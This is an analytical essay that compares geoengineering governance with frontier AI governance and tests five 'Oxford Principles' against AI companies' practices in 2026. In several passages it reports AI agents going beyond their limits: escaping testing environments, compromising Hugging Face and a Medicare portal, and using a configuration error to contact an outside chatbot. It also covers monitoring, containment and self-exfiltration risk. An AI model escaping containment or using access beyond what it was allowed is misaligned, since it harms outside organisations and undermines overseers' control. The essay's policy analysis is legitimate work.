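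In June 2026 DSG and the Institutional Architecture Lab brought together nearly twenty researchers and practitioners from AI, public health, energy and climate intervention. *Readiness Is Not a Destination* (Peterson, 2026) reports that one participant asked who benefits if governance stays weak. The question matters for both AI and geoengineering because it suggests that some rules are delayed because somebody wants them to be. The participants cited carbon removal, where investment outpaced both governance and demand, as a cautionary case. They also concluded that "principles alone cannot govern research" without institutions to apply them.

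Neither piece draws a detailed lesson from AI's history. The series suggests that SRM specialists find the comparison promising, but it gives less evidence that they have learned much from it yet. DSG's *Governance and Policy Resources*, a general guide to analogies for SRM, points to genetically modified organisms and space instead.

### Why AI researchers chose other analogies

Researchers looking for precedents for AI have also mostly looked at fields other than geoengineering. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), written for the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025), Wiener and Rowell looked for lessons in climate change policy, a much broader subject than geoengineering.

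Vermeer chose the four cases on RAND's list mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance, and also because the cases differ from one another. Geoengineering had no such advocates, and it has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for advocates to point to. Its absence from the list therefore does not mean that anyone considered and rejected it.

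Vermeer concludes that the right precedent depends on the kind of AI system. Nuclear-style international control might suit systems that are dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, while low-risk systems could be governed more lightly, somewhat like the internet. Genetic engineering may be a better precedent for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. SRM would fit awkwardly into this scheme. It needs aircraft or balloons that others can see, which makes it easier to police than software, but it may be cheap enough for many countries to attempt.

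Hatz makes the best case for using an imperfect analogy. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison could be useful without being close. Researchers took from it concepts for describing rivalry between states and warnings about approaches that had failed, and it made ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Geoengineering can provide similar warnings, because it has a long record of voluntary codes that could not bind private companies, but it is much less useful as a source of working institutions to copy.

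### Where the technologies are alike

Geoengineering and AI are most alike in that a few people could impose serious risks on everyone else. Nobody could opt out of a change to the stratosphere or a disaster caused by advanced AI. The comparison is weaker for ordinary AI products. A hospital or an employer may use them on people who have no say, but those people are usually easier to identify than the people geoengineering would affect.

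Both technologies also involve deep uncertainty. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk emphasise that SRM would not simply reverse climate change and could have further side effects. Mittelstadt writes that AI developers cannot reliably predict the effects of their design choices and may never learn what those effects were. But developers can run a finished model many times before releasing it, even if the tests miss things, whereas nobody can test a full SRM programme without deploying it.

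*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) applies the control dilemma to AI and describes a "pacing problem", in which governance falls behind technology, partly because developers know more than the people governing them. SRM is still at an early stage of this process. AI as a whole is well past that stage, but each model is easy to withhold before its release, so regulators get a new chance to act with each one.

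### Where the comparison breaks down

Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, still describes solar geoengineering as "theoretical" interventions, whereas more than a billion people already use AI. Banning the deployment of solar geoengineering until governance is in place would take very little away from anyone. A similar ban on all AI would remove tools that people use every day, so it could sensibly apply only to new models or new uses.

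Another difference is that AI companies earn large revenues, so no research funder could hold up their work as one held up the SPICE trial. These companies also compete to bring out better models, and one that comes second may lose its customers. That gives them a stronger incentive to hurry than countries would have with SRM, because a country that came second would already be living with the first country's cooling and would gain little by racing.

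AI also covers many products. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. The same objection applies to comparisons with SRM. "The Oxford Principles" partly answers it, because the paper also deals with a mix of techniques and proposes a separate research protocol for each project. But a protocol for a particle can state the particle's purpose, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its users will do with it.

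The difference in speed may be the hardest to overcome. According to Peterson, scientists might need a decade to attribute climatic effects to SRM, while AI capabilities change within months. Eleven months passed between the SPICE panel's review and the trial's cancellation, and by then an AI company might have replaced the model under review. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest either institutions that can decide quickly or some means of slowing development so that slower institutions can keep up. A stage-gate is one way to slow development, but it works only if the developer has to wait for the decision.

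### Mittelstadt's argument against relying on principles

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI. Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that the agreement among these principles meant little, because they resembled the principles of medical ethics but AI lacked what makes such principles effective in medicine.

Doctors broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and have duties to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI companies' main duties are to their shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, during which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to more specific rules, while AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. Ethics committees and professional boards apply medicine's general principles to individual cases, but AI had no proven method of doing this. A negligent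 doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually carry on working.

Mittelstadt supports the last point with evidence about codes of ethics. One study found that the code of a leading computing association had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of other occupations found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

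He also argued that words such as "fairness" hide disagreement, because people who endorse them can want incompatible things. The term "public good" in the Oxford Principles has the same weakness, and the Commons committee asked the authors to define it.

The argument also counts against expecting the Oxford Principles to work just because AI companies sign up to them. Geoengineering has no licensed profession either, and it is still borrowing from medicine. In *Learning From Public Health Emergencies For Solar Geoengineering Governance*, Marín Penella, Daly and Mastroleo (2026) propose combining a permanent research process with temporary authorisation for emergency use. In medicine, a regulator with legal powers grants that kind of authorisation.

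The argument is weaker against research protocols and stage-gates, which rely on a reviewer's power to refuse approval rather than on developers' professional conscience. That power is more common in geoengineering than in commercial AI. University scientists who study geoengineering already answer to funders and ethics committees, much as medical researchers do.

Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2019. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to turn a general demand for safety into something a reviewer can examine. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A safety case covers less than an Oxford research protocol, which would also deal with ownership and public consultation. Institutions have received less attention than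 methods, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still criticises the AI governance literature for concentrating on principles, risks and compliance.

The European Union has also passed the AI Act, a binding law that, as Hatz notes, borrows its approach to risk from product safety law. The Act does not make AI development a profession, and Mittelstadt thought developers of high-risk systems might need to be licensed. But product safety law has never depended on manufacturers sharing a professional ethic. It puts duties on companies, and regulators can fine those that break them.

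## What would each principle require of frontier AI, and how far is it met?

The five principles would require companies and governments to do much more than they now do about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At the end of 2026, companies disclose a fair amount and give some outsiders access, but largely on terms they set themselves. The public has almost no direct say, and governments mostly lack an established power to block a model's release. No one, including the Oxford authors, appears to have applied each principle to AI, so the AI versions below are an interpretation.

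### A public good in private hands

Principle 1 would require public bodies to regulate frontier AI in the public interest. Private firms could still build the models, but the Oxford Principles presume against exclusive private control of them. Today a few companies own the strongest models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each company decides who may use its models and at what price.

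OpenAI has an unusual check on its power, a Safety and Security Committee within its nonprofit foundation. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee can halt a model's release and must consider only the organisation's mission when it makes safety decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice. The committee therefore uses its power, but it belongs to a private foundation, and Principle 1 calls for a public body.

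The presumption against exclusive control also creates a risk, because the most direct way to end a company's exclusive control of a model is to publish its weights, and nobody can withdraw them afterwards. If the model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, publication might leave the public worse off than the monopoly did. It seems better to share control over the model while keeping its weights secure. A public body could set conditions on the model's use and require fair access. This is close to the 2013 paper's position on intellectual property.

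Fair access to AI would not determine how the income from it is distributed. Bostrom and colleagues note that if very advanced AI replaced most human labour, income would shift from workers to owners of capital, who are fewer and richer. They calculate that 5 per cent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. On their 2017 figures, that share would have been about $530 each. With that much growth, governments could easily afford to ensure that nobody ended up worse off, which is the Pareto standard for the public good. Without it, they would have to decide whose losses to compensate.

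### Whose consent?

Principle 2 requires developers to notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally to get their consent first. Who those people are depends on the stage of the work. A well-contained experiment should affect nobody outside the company, but containment can fail. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had no instruction to target Hugging Face. Nobody had planned to involve the company, so nobody could have asked its permission. At this stage, participation might mean agreeing in advance on emergency contacts and liability with the organisations a test is most likely to reach.

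Public release is much harder, because nearly everyone is affected. Customers can accept a risk only for themselves, and a disaster caused by advanced AI would also hit people who had never used it. A company therefore couldn't rely on the argument that its customers consent by using the product, even though the Oxford paper accepts consent revealed through market behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies developing models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

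No company could ask eight billion people about each model. Elected governments could decide on their behalf, as they do when they license a nuclear power station, and hold hearings for groups with particular concerns. OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. That would give people an indirect say over the rules, though probably not over any particular model. It would also leave out people in countries with no influence over the governments concerned, whereas the Oxford Principles call for every affected country to be represented.

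Bostrom and colleagues raise the deeper objection that highly persuasive AI could make consent worthless. If a model can talk people into almost anything, their agreement to its release is poor evidence that release is in their interests. Developers are not yet good at measuring this danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the company's approach to assessing harmful manipulation as still at an early stage.

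A partial answer is to consult people before the model exists, keep AI systems out of the consultation, and let people reverse the decision later. This would stop a developer from using a model to win approval for the same model. But once persuasive models were in general use, the people being consulted would already be talking to them every day. These steps would then help less, so consent can't be the only safeguard.

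### Disclosure and the cryptography findings

Developers following Principle 3 would publish their plans and all their results, including failures and results from work that never leaves the laboratory. OpenAI already publishes some failures involving its agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. By mid-October 2026 it had described 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements among staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

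This compares well with the drug companies that "The Oxford Principles" discusses, but OpenAI still chooses what to publish. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its agents had escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents. The state and the company may count incidents differently, so the gap between those 80 and the 19 that OpenAI disclosed does not prove that it hid the rest.

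The timing of disclosure matters too. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The three-month delay disregarded the moral reason for disclosure given in the Oxford Principles, and the government could also have acted sooner had it known.

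Cryptography is a severe test of the rule against secrecy, which has no exception for national security. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

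A strict reading of Principle 3 would require full publication, which seems wrong. Encryption protects bank accounts and medical records, and a published method of breaking it could help criminals long before everyone had switched to something safer. The Oxford discussion of the H5N1 bird flu papers offers a better rule, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict publication. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have to convince an independent reviewer that publication would do harm, and commit to publishing once the danger had passed. Security researchers commonly do something similar when they report a flaw privately to a product's maker and publish it after a fix.

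The companies announced the restriction, so other people can at least question it. But sharing secrets with one government also carries the risk that Jason Blackstock described to the Commons committee when discussing classified SRM research. Other countries may suspect that the United States is keeping the weaknesses for its own use, and may start secret programmes in response.

### Assessors who need permission

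METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 comes close to what Principle 4 requires. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

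Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about risk. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

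Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious and not purely self-interested objection to full disclosure, since a faster race could be more dangerous for everyone. A company would also show an assessor less if it expected the assessor to publish everything. But outsiders can still check confidential evidence. Bank examiners read records they cannot publish and have legal powers to act on what they find. A public AI regulator could work the same way, whereas METR depends on an invitation and has no power to stop anything.

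METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

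OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four outside organisations that would work on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

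METR is on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that also covered Google and Meta. There are evidently few qualified assessors, which increases the risk that they share the assumptions of the people they assess. Their remit is also narrower than Principle 4 would require. METR studied how fast AI was speeding up AI research and whether models might act against their developers' wishes. Principle 4 would also have assessors examine social and economic effects, and whether society was becoming unable to do without the technology.

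International agreements have not filled these gaps. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). That promise is weak if each company decides for itself when testing is appropriate.

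### Governance before deployment

For AI, deployment includes use inside the company that built the model. METR argued in 2025 that a model used internally could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control, and that tests just before public release would come too late to catch this. Principle 5 would therefore require robust governance before employees start to rely on a model, as well as before customers do.

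Proposals for binding rules on frontier AI date back to at least 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed risk assessments before deployment and discussed licences for frontier models and supervisory bodies with enforcement powers. Companies then wrote many of the rules themselves, in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. The rules can go out of date quickly. By August 2026, OpenAI considered its original safety framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that could hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

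The United States comes closer to requiring government approval before release, although its government did not set out to do so. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

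The Commerce Department has shown that a government can stop a frontier model, whereas no voluntary geoengineering code has ever enabled anyone to stop a private company. That still falls short of Principle 5, because The Oxford Principles called for structures that people could hold to account, with disclosure and a right of appeal. By November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Developers and the public can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the criteria.

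The European Union and California have more conventional laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with the California law and with the code of practice under the EU Act. As enacted, neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

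The hardest objection to making developers wait is that a careful company or country would lose ground to a careless one. OpenAI accepts this and concludes that developers need shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its plan for a series of capability thresholds, essentially a stage-gate for the whole industry. At each threshold, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI has left open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass it, and the plan would do little about a company or country that refused to join.

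### One model, from training to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages of a frontier model's development: training, use by employees, and release. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This closely resembles the Oxford scheme, though nothing suggests that OpenAI took it from there.

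During training, the model has no live access to the internet, and OpenAI monitors everything it does. The company does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies on containment. Before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Internal use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the monitoring alerts from staff use. Outside parties test the most capable models.

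The reviewers at each step are mostly insiders. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions and that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees them (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group only made recommendations, which leadership could reject.

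| | OpenAI's reviews | Oxford stage-gate |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Mostly company staff, with outside testers for the most capable models before public release | A competent third party at every stage |
| Who can refuse? | The company's leadership and the foundation's committee | The third party |
| What becomes public? | Test results at release, and incidents that OpenAI chooses to disclose | Plans and all results at every stage |
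| What does the review cover? | The model's behaviour, security and misuse | All five principles, including ownership and consent |

AI companies do sometimes hold back their own models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet safety standards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model that the company first gave to staff for limited use. That use exposed failures the company's tests had missed, so it suspended access and built new tests. An outside reviewer might well have missed the same failures, since nobody had a test for them. The case for outside review is that OpenAI loses money and falls behind competitors whenever it delays a release, so a reviewer with no stake in the release would find it easier to insist on waiting.

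A reviewer applying the Oxford Principles would also want a research protocol before training began. OpenAI has moved in this direction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company treats full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents.

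Recent incidents make a strong case for reviewing projects this early. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after the Hugging Face breach. On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests.

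"The Oxford Principles" would leave climate modelling to a university ethics committee and apply stricter review to outdoor experiments. Like climate modelling, frontier AI research takes place on computers, but under this scheme it belongs with outdoor experiments because it has already affected outsiders who had no part in it.
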